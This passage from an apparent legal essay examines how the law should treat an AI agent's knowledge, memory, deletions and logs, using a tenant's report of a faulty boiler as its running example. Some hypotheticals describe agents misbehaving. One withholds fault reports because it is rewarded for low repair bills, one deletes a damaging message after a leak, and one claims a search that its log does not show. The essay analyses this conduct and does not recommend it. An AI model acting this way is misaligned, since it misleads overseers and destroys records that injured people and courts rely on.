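A duty to report would also affect many people who would never hurt anyone. If ten of a chatbot's 100 million users were planning a serious attack, a detector that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of the other users would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about 1 flag in 1,100 would be correct.

Human review could greatly improve this. If reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent users and kept eight of the nine attackers, the police would receive 108 names, including those of the eight attackers. Officers could investigate 108 people with some care, but probably not 10,000. Even so, 100 innocent people would come under suspicion, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous. The *Tarasoff* majority accepted unnecessary warnings from therapists who knew their patients, but it did not consider a company that monitors millions of strangers.

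Reporting could also discourage people from seeking help. Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, thought patients would avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts if they expected therapists to disclose them, and that violence might increase as a result. Users who tell a chatbot about their anger might react the same way.

Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canada should require AI companies to be more open about their safety practices instead of making them report users. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objects that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no public accountability when they get it wrong. Publishing their reporting thresholds and number of referrals would meet part of that objection without sending more names to the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, went beyond openness and asked OpenAI to reassess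 for possible referral every message it had flagged in the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

The wording of a duty would affect how hard companies look for danger. If it covered only threats employees had recognized, a company could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer messages. If it covered every threat the company should have recognized, it would give the company a reason to scan all conversations and report any doubtful case.

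A statute could reduce both problems by requiring human review of flagged messages and setting the threshold for a report. California set a similar threshold for therapists in 1985. They are generally liable for failing to protect others only if a patient tells them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. They can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

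## What an agent is taken to know and whether it may forget

Duties to warn and to repair usually depend on what someone knew. Suppose a tenant messages a property company about a yellow flame, but no human reads the message because an AI agent handles the inbox. Fourteen months later, the message is still in storage. The tenant's lawyer would argue that the company had known about the fault all along, and the company would reply that nobody who worked there had heard of it.

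### Four legal terms and one message

| Term | Meaning | The tenant's message |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The actor is in fact aware of something | A manager reads the message and has it in mind when choosing which boilers to inspect |
| Constructive knowledge | The law treats the actor as knowing something it should have found out | Nobody opens the message, but a reasonable manager would have |
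| Wilful blindness | The actor strongly suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it | A manager who has heard rumors of gas faults tells staff not to open messages about boilers |
| Imputation | The law treats what an agent knows as known by the person it acts for | An employee reads the message and tells nobody, but the law treats the company as knowing |

The line between actual and constructive knowledge is blurred. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about cryptocurrency trades, the Singapore Court of Appeal explained that actual knowledge means what a party really knew. Courts cannot observe this directly, so they usually infer it from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have known. Constructive knowledge requires only that a reasonable person in the same position would have known.

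DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of a real estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundation. She has reason to know about the termites because the facts she already has point to them. A colleague who never visits the building lacks that clue, but should know about the termites if the job included inspecting the building. The yellow flame is a similar clue, since anyone who has read the message and knows about boilers has reason to suspect carbon monoxide.

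Courts generally treat wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge. Judges sometimes call it "Nelsonian" knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who put a telescope to his blind eye in 1801 to avoid seeing an order to retreat. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

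The poisoned tenant can usually rely on constructive knowledge, because negligence law covers what the company should have known. Other claims, such as fraud, require more. If the company sold the building before the leak and assured the buyer that it knew of no gas faults, the buyer would have to show that the company knew this was false, or at least did not care whether it was true.

### From agent to principal

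In agency law, an agent is a person or organization that acts for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats the principal as having notice of any fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers opened packages of shingles printed with the maker's purchase terms, including an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration. The court imputed the roofers' notice of the terms to the homeowners who had hired them, so the homeowners could not plead ignorance.

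The usual justification for imputation is that agents have a duty to pass on what they learn, so the law presumes that they did. DeMott, who led the drafting of that Restatement, finds this incomplete and emphasizes incentives. An agent who earns a commission only if a sale goes through may keep quiet about bad news, and the principal may prefer not to hear it. Imputation removes the principal's advantage in not being told. The argument applies well to AI agents. If a deployer rewarded its agent for low repair bills and the agent stopped reporting faults, the silence would be a predictable result of the deployer's choices.

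However, Section 5.03 does not directly cover the building agent. Kleinberger (2011) states the conventional view that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent" in this legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can still use agency law and similar doctrines to attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it.

A court may not need to settle this for the tenant's message. American law has a separate rule for notifications, which are communications sent to affect legal rights. A notification to an agent with authority to receive it normally counts against the principal at once. If the company told tenants to report faults to the address that its AI agent monitors, it would have a weak argument that it never received a report sent there. Memory matters more for facts that arrive indirectly, such as a remark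 about the flame in a plumber's invoice for another job.

American and English law also differ on whether it matters where an agent learned something. In an English case from 1884, a company secretary learned at a family gathering, on the day of a relative's funeral, that someone had a claim on the company's shares. The court refused to impute the secretary's knowledge to the company. Most American courts would ignore the setting unless the agent owed someone else a duty of confidence, on the ground that an agent's mind "cannot be divided into compartments". A developer can divide an AI agent's memory, however, by giving it a separate store for each landlord it serves, so that what it learned from one landlord would be unavailable when it worked for another.

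### The barrels in Boston

The leading American case on an agent's memory is *The Distilled Spirits*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1870. Three years earlier, a tax collector in Boston had seized 278 barrels of spirits. Traders had used fraudulent bonds to withdraw spirits from government-bonded warehouses, pretending they would send them to Maine for export, and had sold them in and around Boston without paying tax. Harrington, who claimed 124 of the barrels, said he knew nothing of the fraud, but there was evidence that he had bought through an agent, Boyden. The trial judge told the jury that if Boyden had known of the fraud, his knowledge bound Harrington, and the jury found against 50 of Harrington's barrels.

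Harrington's lawyers argued that an agent's knowledge should count only if he acquired it during the very transaction in dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict, holding that an agent's earlier knowledge also counts if it was "present to his mind" when he made the purchase. Whether a court should presume this depends on how much time had passed and on the other circumstances. The court quoted the English judge Lord Eldon, who was unwilling to hold that an attorney had forgotten by evening what he learned that morning.

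The court allowed principals themselves no such excuse. What someone tells a principal directly, "he is bound to recollect".

Later courts continued to excuse principals when agents forgot. In *Constant v. University of Rochester* (1889), an attorney had handled an earlier mortgage on the same property for another client. The New York court required clear proof that he still remembered it, and noted that he had handled an "enormous amount of business" of the same kind. DeMott prefers to presume that agents remember what they learned recently, because it is convenient to forget bad news once its consequences are clear.

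### When nothing fades

Because memories fade, the time since a human agent learned something is useful evidence of whether the agent still remembers it. The age of stored text is not evidence of whether an AI agent still has it, since the text does not fade. If "present to his mind" means only that the agent still possesses the information, everything the agent has kept meets the condition.

The phrase could instead refer to the text in the model's context window when it makes the decision, but that reading leads to strange results. An agent that saved nothing before its session ended at noon would have forgotten by evening what it knew that morning, which Lord Eldon refused to assume about an attorney. A three-year-old message, however, might be in the window because a search happened to fetch it.

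Proof would be easier with an AI agent, though. A court has to guess what an attorney remembered, but it can check a complete log to see which text was in the agent's context when it accepted the boiler certificate. It cannot tell from the log whether the model used that text.

### Three answers for stored information

In the example so far, the agent put the risk at 1 in 500, so it had evidently used the message. Suppose instead that the agent filed the message the day it arrived and never looked at it again. If each of the 400 flats sends five messages a month, the archive holds 28,000 messages by the time of the leak. There are at least three ways to decide what the company knew.

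**The company knows everything in its agent's store.** This is simple to apply and resembles the rule that principals must recollect what they are told. But it would treat the company as knowing all 28,000 messages equally well, including the trivial and mistaken ones. If an executive honestly told a buyer that there were no known gas faults, the company could still be treated as having lied if the store contained a report of one. The company could best protect itself by storing less, but that would put tenants at greater risk.

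**The company knows only what its agent retrieved.** This rule is closest to *The Distilled Spirits*. Under it, the company knew about the flame on the day the agent read the message, but not when the agent later accepted the certificate. Its weakness is that a company could stay ignorant by using an agent that rarely searched.

**A court should treat the company as knowing what a proper search would have found.** A careful operator would search for earlier reports about a boiler before accepting a certificate for it, so the company should be treated as knowing what those reports said. As with the superior-ability rule, how much searching is reasonable depends on the cost of the search and the danger involved.

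The three answers give different results as the facts change:

| | Agent never searched, and a proper search would have found the message | Agent found the message and ignored it | A proper search would have missed the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stored | Known | Known | Known |
| Only what the agent retrieved | Not known | Known | Not known |
| What a proper search would find | Known | Known | Not known |

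The case in the last column can happen, because even a careful search can miss a vaguely worded message. After the leak, anyone could write a query that finds the message, and jurors might wonder why the company didn't. It is fairer to judge the company by the search a careful operator would have run before the leak.

The third answer works best for negligence, which already covers what people should have found out. It works poorly for fraud and for crimes that require actual knowledge, because it would treat an inadequate search as dishonesty. In those cases, courts would do better to treat the agent as knowing only what it retrieved, and to use the doctrine of wilful blindness against companies that avoid searching.

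### Adding up what different people know

Sometimes no single person or agent has all the facts. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a customer named James McDonough had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on each of 31 visits by cashing several checks, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 and did not. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew about the reporting requirement. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew.

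The appeals court upheld the conviction. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a company can willfully break this law through its employees' collective knowledge or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. Otherwise, a bank could avoid liability by dividing up its work so that nobody understood enough to be guilty.

Other courts have been wary of combining what different people know, especially to prove dishonesty. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected this method of proving that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. In the English case of *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but his agent, who did not, praised it to a buyer. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's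 knowledge with the agent's statements when neither person had been dishonest.

AI agents weaken one objection to collective knowledge, that employees in different departments have no practical way to combine what they know. Agents that share a memory store can read what the others have learned and combine it. But 28,000 messages make about 392 million pairs, and a company cannot be expected to notice every pair that turns out to matter. The case for collective knowledge is much stronger when two reports from the same flat both suggest carbon monoxide, because a routine check of the flat's history would show both.

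### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure corporate knowledge. The idea is that a company knows a fact to the extent that its people and systems can establish it quickly and reliably. Any procedure for doing so, such as a search followed by a summary and a check, has a combined error rate:

total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

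Retrieval error covers missing or wrong documents, generation error covers statements that the model makes up, and verification error covers failures of the final check. The formula assumes that the three are independent. The procedure's score is then

score = (1 − total error) ÷ (1 + T ÷ τ*)

where T is the expected time it takes and τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score for a fact is that of its best available procedure. If the score reaches a threshold, θ, the company counts as knowing the fact.

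Suppose the building agent can check a boiler's history in one minute, with error rates of 10%, 2% and 5%. The total error is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 16%. With a reference time of one hour, the score is 0.82. A clerk who read all 28,000 messages at five seconds each would need about 39 hours and, even with an error rate of 5%, would score 0.02. If the threshold is 0.7, a company counts as knowing about the flame if it has the agent, but not if it has only the clerk.

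Perrier connects the scores to the legal categories:

- **Actual knowledge:** the company ran a procedure whose score, after a cautious allowance for uncertainty in its error rates, met a high threshold.
- **Constructive knowledge:** a procedure with a good enough score was available, but the company did not run it.
- **Wilful blindness:** the procedure was very cheap or nearly certain to be right, and the company deliberately avoided it, for example by disabling a search index.
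- **Recklessness:** the company relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that it was unreliable, or without testing it at all.
- **Negligence:** the company failed to maintain systems that could establish enough of the important facts.

For negligence, Perrier uses an index that divides the total weight of the facts a company can establish by the total weight of all the facts that matter. If gas faults have a weight of 5, wiring 3 and locks 2, a landlord whose systems can detect only wiring and lock problems scores 0.5.

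The company can estimate the error rates by testing. If 10% of 1,000 representative test searches fail, it can be 95% confident, using a standard statistical bound, that the true failure rate is below 13.9%. Records of such tests would help a court decide whether a search that missed the message was a rare failure or a predictable one.

However, the formulas leave the hardest choices to the court, including which reference time to use. If the court chooses one minute, the agent's score drops to 0.42 and the company is no longer taken to know about the flame. If it chooses 1,000 hours, the clerk's score rises to 0.91 and even the company without an agent is taken to know.

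The score also does not account for whether the company had any reason to look. A search for a yellow flame in one particular flat is quick and accurate, but only someone who already suspects a problem would run it. In one of Perrier's own examples, a reliable monitoring system finds that a medical device fails too often, and Perrier concludes that the score for the device's safety is low. But the formula uses the system's speed and error rates, not its findings, so the score should be high. The score is more useful as evidence of how good a company's search was than as a definition of knowledge.

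### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine v. B2C2*, two companies' software made contracts at night while no human was watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it automatically. The trouble developed in steps:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program had supplied nearly all the market-making orders on the exchange, so the supply of orders gradually dried up.
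2. On April 19, with few orders left, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought Ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.
3. The best price available was B2C2's fallback. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the software to ask for 10 bitcoins per Ether if it ever lacked market prices to work from. The going rate was about 0.04.

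In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for Ether worth about 12. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the law of mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if a party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But B2C2's staff did not know the trades were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

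The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote B2C2's program until the trades took place. The software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behavior could be traced to his choices. Quoine would have had to show that he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price, and that he acted to exploit this. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 and had no sinister motive. To have known of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about any contract term. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

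Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. Any human trader who saw the prices would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong. Early the next morning, B2C2 itself sent Quoine a message about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) explains that Lord Mance would have adapted the law so that it was enough for the parties to recognize a fundamental mistake as soon as they learned of the trade. He thought it could be unconscionable to insist on keeping the benefit of a mistake after discovering it.

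The majority reasonably answered that traders who let software make their contracts have agreed to do without a final check of the terms. Undoing trades can also affect third parties. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoins before Quoine reversed the trades. Lord Mance replied that a court could protect third parties when deciding whether to set a contract aside.

The majority's approach is much harder to apply to AI agents built on language models. The building agent's developers wrote no code for responding to a yellow flame, and they have never heard of the flat. A court that considered only the developers' knowledge would conclude that nobody knew about the message. The majority also considered what the person running the software learned later, but that does not help if only the agent reads the messages.

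Lord Mance's approach transfers more easily to AI agents, because it starts from what a person would have understood on seeing the facts. It still needs limits, since a person shown a single message after a leak will find its meaning obvious. The case for attributing an AI agent's information to its deployer would be strongest if the log showed that the agent had identified a price as an obvious error and traded anyway, which Boonen's program could not have done.

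### Forgetting on purpose

The more a company is taken to know from its records, the more reason it has to delete them. Deletion is usually lawful. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the US Supreme Court noted that businesses commonly have policies for destroying documents and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them.

The schedule has to be reasonable, though. In *Lewy v. Remington Arms* (1988), a rifle went off and shot a woman, and the manufacturer had destroyed older customer complaints under a three-year policy. The appeals court suggested that three years might be long enough to keep telephone messages but too short for complaints. By that reasoning, a landlord could delete messages about parcel deliveries after a year but should keep a report of a gas fault at least until someone has dealt with it. If the company deleted the yellow-flame message after twelve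 months, it would still have had notice from the day the message arrived, but that notice would be harder to prove.

The rules become stricter once a lawsuit is likely. Parties in the United States must then take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information, and lawyers in England must tell their clients to preserve documents that a routine schedule would otherwise delete. After the leak, the property company would have to suspend deletion of the original messages, the agent's memory store and its activity logs. The logs may be the only evidence of what the agent retrieved.

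Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party lost information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

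By contrast, data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom bars organizations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and people can often have their data erased. Exceptions cover data that an organization must keep by law or needs for legal claims. If the tenant moved out and asked for erasure, the company could probably delete her chat about a lost key but keep the record of the flame while the boiler was still in use.

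The two duties clashed in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025, a New York judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its obligation under the order to keep new conversations ended that September.

An agent that can clear its own memory, one of the abilities on O'Keefe's list, raises a problem of intent. Suppose the building agent deletes the yellow-flame message the day after the leak, while tidying its memory. Rule 37(e) reserves the harshest penalties for a party that meant to destroy evidence, and the agent is not a party. If nobody at the company told it to delete anything, the tenant may be limited to the milder measures, even if the agent wrote in its reasoning that the message was damaging.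 She would have a good argument that the company failed to take reasonable steps, because it could have switched off the agent's permission to delete.

The company's position would be worse if, before the leak, it had arranged for the agent to forget. A general deletion schedule adopted to save money or protect privacy is not wilful blindness, because the company is not trying to avoid any particular fact. A manager who hears of three yellow flames and then sets the agent to discard messages about boilers probably meets both conditions in *Global-Tech*. To tell these cases apart, a court would need a record of who changed the setting, when, and what the agent then deleted, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

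## Rules that count on people forgetting

Companies lose more information because people forget it than because they delete it, and lawmakers have long taken this into account. They let witnesses consult notes, bar lawsuits over events long past, and let employees leave with much of what they remember. An AI agent with a complete archive disrupts some of these rules but has little effect on others, depending on what other purposes each rule serves.

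### Witnesses and their notes

Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets ordinary witnesses testify only about matters they know about personally. The manager of the 400 flats could describe the yellow-flame message if she had read it, but not if she had only heard about it from a colleague. The rule puts the person who saw or heard something in front of the jury, where the other side can question her, and has little to do with forgetting.

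Two other rules deal directly with forgetting. Under Rule 612, a witness whose memory fails may look at a note to revive it. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *United States v. Rappy* (1946) that almost anything could revive a memory, even a song or a scent. The witness must then testify from her revived memory, and the opposing lawyer can usually inspect the note and question her about it.

Rule 803(5) applies when the note doesn't help the witness remember. It is an exception to the ban on hearsay, which is a statement someone made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of its contents. The witness must once have known the facts and must now remember them too poorly to testify fully. She must also have made or approved the note while her memory was fresh, and it must be accurate. Her lawyer may then read it aloud, but the jurors do not get the paper itself unless the other side offers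 it, because they might give it more weight than live testimony.

Both rules depend on the difference between remembering and reading. If the manager looks at a repair invoice and says she now remembers the repair, a lawyer can ask about something the invoice omits, such as who else was in the room. An AI agent given the same invoice can discuss it fluently whether or not it handled the repair. Its answers would reveal little about what it had "remembered", so the opposing lawyer would need to see everything in its context window.

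This problem will not arise in court testimony soon, because the federal rules allow only a person to be a witness. An agent's records reach the jury in other ways. The tenant can use her own message to show that the company received a warning. The company's routine logs can usually be admitted under the business records exception, which does not require anyone to have forgotten anything. Perfect recall therefore makes Rule 803(5) largely unnecessary for agents, with little loss to anyone.

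### "I do not recall"

Witnesses often say they do not recall something, and many are telling the truth. The answer is also useful to a dishonest witness, because a prosecutor has to show that the witness did remember to prove that the answer was perjury.

Courts tolerate genuine forgetting even when it is unfair to the other side. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), an attacker beat prison counselor John Foster with a metal pipe, damaging his memory. A few weeks later, Foster identified James Owens to an FBI agent as the attacker. By the trial, he remembered making the identification but not seeing who hit him. The US Supreme Court still allowed the identification because Owens's lawyer had been able to cross-examine Foster and the jury could see how poor his memory was.

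A company cannot claim to have forgotten as easily as an individual can. Under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company questioned before trial must send someone to testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization", and that person has to prepare. If the building agent can find the yellow-flame message in a minute, the company's representative should have asked it to look, and "I do not recall" would not be an adequate answer. A manager testifying only for herself could still give that answer honestly, but few jurors would believe her if the log showed that the agent had sent her a reminder the previous week and she had opened it.

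### The log and the later explanation

Suppose after the leak a manager asks the agent why it accepted the contractor's certificate. The agent answers that it searched the earlier messages and found no mention of gas, but the activity log contains no record of a search. The log is much better evidence than the agent's answer, provided the log is complete and the agent could not edit it.

The agent's answer is new text. If the original session has ended, the model may have only the certificate and the question to work from, and it can easily compose a plausible reason from those. Even an explanation given in the same session can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had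 done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. This is a clear case of an explanation that did not match the process, although the model is old and small, and adding two numbers is very different from making a decision about a boiler.

People also give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favored the pair on the far right, yet none mentioned its position as a reason. Courts have always heard testimony of this kind, and cross-examination may not expose the mistake when the witness believes what she says. But with an AI agent, a court can check the explanation against a record made at the time.

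*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) is a precedent for preferring an agent's log to an explanation requested later. A railroad wanted to use a statement that its engineer, who had since died, gave two days after a collision at a crossing. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not railroading. An agent's log of its searches helps a company run a building, while an explanation that a lawyer requests after a poisoning mostly helps with the lawsuit. By the same reasoning, a court should be slow to let a company offer such an explanation in its own defense.

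Some agents also write out their reasoning before they act. That text is more useful than a later explanation because nobody had a lawsuit in mind when the agent wrote it. It can still leave out what led to the decision, so it is less reliable as evidence of why the agent acted than as a record of what it wrote.

### Proposed Rule 707

A manager who reads an agent's explanation on a screen has personal knowledge of the words. If a colleague had spoken them, the hearsay rule would normally stop the manager from repeating them in court to prove they were true. But the federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement.

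Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, regards this as a gap. In an abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to determine which ones a jury may hear.

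The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, compared AI output to expert opinion rather than to hearsay. It reasoned that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same opinion from a human would have to pass the tests for expert evidence. The party would have to show that the output would help the jury, was based on sufficient data, and came from reliable methods reliably applied to the facts.

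The committee revised the draft after public comments. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" because most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. It would require notice to the other side before trial. It would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output, although in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

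On that draft, different records from the same building agent would get different treatment:

| Evidence | What the tenant wants to prove | Would draft Rule 707 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Her message | The company received a warning | No, because a person wrote it |
| The log of the agent's searches | The agent never looked for the message | Probably not, because it records events and contains no opinion |
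| The estimate of 1 in 500 | The boiler really was that dangerous | Probably |
| The same estimate | The company had a reason to send an engineer | Probably not, because the estimate need not be correct to be a warning |
| The agent's later explanation | Why it accepted the certificate | Uncertain |

The third row could be expensive for the tenant, who would probably need an expert and the developer's pooled records of other boilers to show that the estimate was reliable. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. This would help her a little, but the note is written for the person resisting AI evidence, and here the tenant would be offering it.

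The note also tells judges to review "what records the system keeps, what is deleted" and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. These are the right questions to ask about an agent's memory, and judges don't need a new rule to ask them, because they can already ask for evidence that a system produces accurate results before they admit its output.

Rule 707 will not be in force for some time. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised version yet and to consult technology experts in the fall. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium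 on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

Some commenters wanted the committee to wait because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Delay most harms defendants in those cases, who may be unable to find out how a system reached its answer.

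### Time limits on lawsuits

Most legal claims expire. In England, a person usually has six years to sue for breach of contract and three years to sue over a personal injury. The three years run from the injury or from when the person knew enough about it, whichever is later. One reason for these limits is that evidence becomes less reliable with age. The US Supreme Court wrote that "what has been forgotten can rarely be shown" in *Barker v. Wingo* (1972), a criminal case about delayed trials.

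Justice Michael McHugh of the High Court of Australia quoted that line in *Brisbane South Regional Health Authority v Taylor* (1996), in which a woman wanted to sue over surgery she had undergone in 1979. He gave four reasons for time limits:

- As time passes, evidence is likely to be lost.
- It can be oppressive to sue someone long after the events.
- People and businesses need to be able to plan on the basis that old claims are over.
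- The public has an interest in disputes ending quickly.

A complete archive weakens only the first of these. A landlord who sold a building fifteen years ago has spent the money and perhaps let the insurance lapse. A perfect record of every repair would not make a new claim easier to plan for.

Even the first reason still partly applies. The archive would contain the tenant's message, but not the smell in the kitchen or what the plumber said on the stairs, and somebody may have scrapped the boiler years ago. Recall may also be one-sided, because the company has its agent's logs while the tenant has her own memory and whatever is on her phone. If she can get the logs, they help her as much as the company. If the company kept only the favorable ones, a late trial could be less fair than one that relied on both sides' faded memories.

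Legislatures therefore have little reason to lengthen time limits just because agents remember. But perfect recall can change the result under existing limits. English judges may allow a late personal injury claim if that would be fair, and they must consider, among other things, how far the delay has weakened the evidence. A defendant with complete logs would find it hard to argue that it has.

Recall can also make a claim expire sooner. Suppose a property company bought its building in 2019 after a surveyor carelessly missed a badly fitted flue. The ordinary six-year limit ran out in 2025, but for hidden damage English law also allows three years from when the company knew, or could reasonably have found out, the important facts. In March 2024, the building agent stored a plumber's invoice that described the flue. The managers first heard about it in March 2026. The company can sue until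 March 2029 if the three years run from the managers' discovery, but only until March 2027 if they run from when the agent stored the invoice.

A court would have to decide whether a proper search would have found the invoice, as it would when deciding what the company knew about the yellow flame. A company that relies on its agent's memory to run the building has no good argument for ignoring that memory when it wants more time to sue.

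### What a departing employee may take

An employee who changes jobs takes a lot of information with her. Some of it is general skill, such as how to tell a good plumber from a bad one, which she may normally use anywhere. Some of it may be a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), employees left an insurance agency in Washington State for a competitor and solicited its clients. The trial judge awarded the agency no compensation for client information the employees had used from memory rather than from documents. The state supreme court rejected that distinction, holding that a client list that qualifies as a trade secret is protected whether an employee photocopies it or memorizes it.

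Memory still matters in practice, because few people can memorize a long list and nobody can search a former employee's memory. English law may be more lenient about the use of what former employees remember. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chicken from refrigerated vans and set up a rival business. He knew its customers, routes and prices, but the Court of Appeal did not consider that information secret enough to protect after he had left. Both courts looked at how secret the information was, so neither result depends on where he or the insurance employees had kept it.

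The *Nowogroski* rule works for an AI agent without any change, because storing a secret in a database or a model's weights does not make it less secret. The freedom to use general skill is harder to justify for an agent. Courts protect it mainly because people have to earn a living, and a plumber who could not use what she had learned would be tied to one employer for life. An agent does not need to earn a living. The public also benefits when good methods spread. That reason does apply to agents, but it is weaker, and a client could reasonably ask to be paid for the lessons a developer takes from its files.

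### Unaided memory and rival clients

Some confidentiality agreements include a "residuals" clause, which lets the company receiving confidential information use whatever its staff retain in their "unaided memory", usually on condition that they did not memorize it in order to reuse it. The clause is meant to avoid disputes about where an engineer got an idea. The company giving the information can tolerate this because people mostly remember the gist. An engineer who reads a list of 4,000 prices may remember that the prices are low, but not all 4,000 numbers.

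An agent that remembers all the prices would turn this small concession into a license to use the whole list. Whether it does so depends on which kind of memory counts:

- Text in the context window is like a document open on a desk, so using it is not unaided.
- An external memory store is like a filing cabinet. Calling it "memory" should not change the result.
- A model's weights are the closest match to a person's unaided memory. But they normally take in a client's documents only if someone decides to train on them, and that looks much like deliberate memorization.

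Many of these clauses refer to individuals or employees, and a court would probably read them as covering only people. It is less clear whether a clause about what a company's "representatives" retain is limited to people. Two companies signing such a clause today should add a sentence stating that it does not cover AI systems.

The danger is greatest when one agent serves rivals. Suppose two landlords on the same street use the same agent service, and one landlord tells the service the lowest rent they will accept for each empty flat. The other would pay well for that information. Keeping a separate memory store for each client should prevent the service from revealing it.

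Professional firms have faced this problem with human memories. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), KPMG had worked for Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei and learned a lot about his finances. It then agreed to investigate what had happened to funds he had managed, and tried to keep the staff who knew his confidential information apart from the new team. The House of Lords stopped KPMG because a firm in that position must show that there is no real risk of the information reaching the new client, and a barrier set up in a hurry between colleagues was not enough.

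Separate databases should meet that test more easily than separate offices, since a developer can check the separation, while office staff can still gossip. Training the agent on both landlords' files is much riskier. Suppose it answers 50,000 questions a month for the second landlord, 1 in 100 touches on something the first landlord wants kept secret, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of the leaks that would otherwise follow. One leak would still occur every two months on average, which is a real risk. The service can avoid this risk by not training on either landlord's files.

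### Songs that people remember by accident

Copyright law forbids copying, so a songwriter who independently writes the same tune as someone else does not infringe. Because few copiers confess, courts infer copying from evidence that the songwriter had access to the earlier tune and that the two tunes are very similar.

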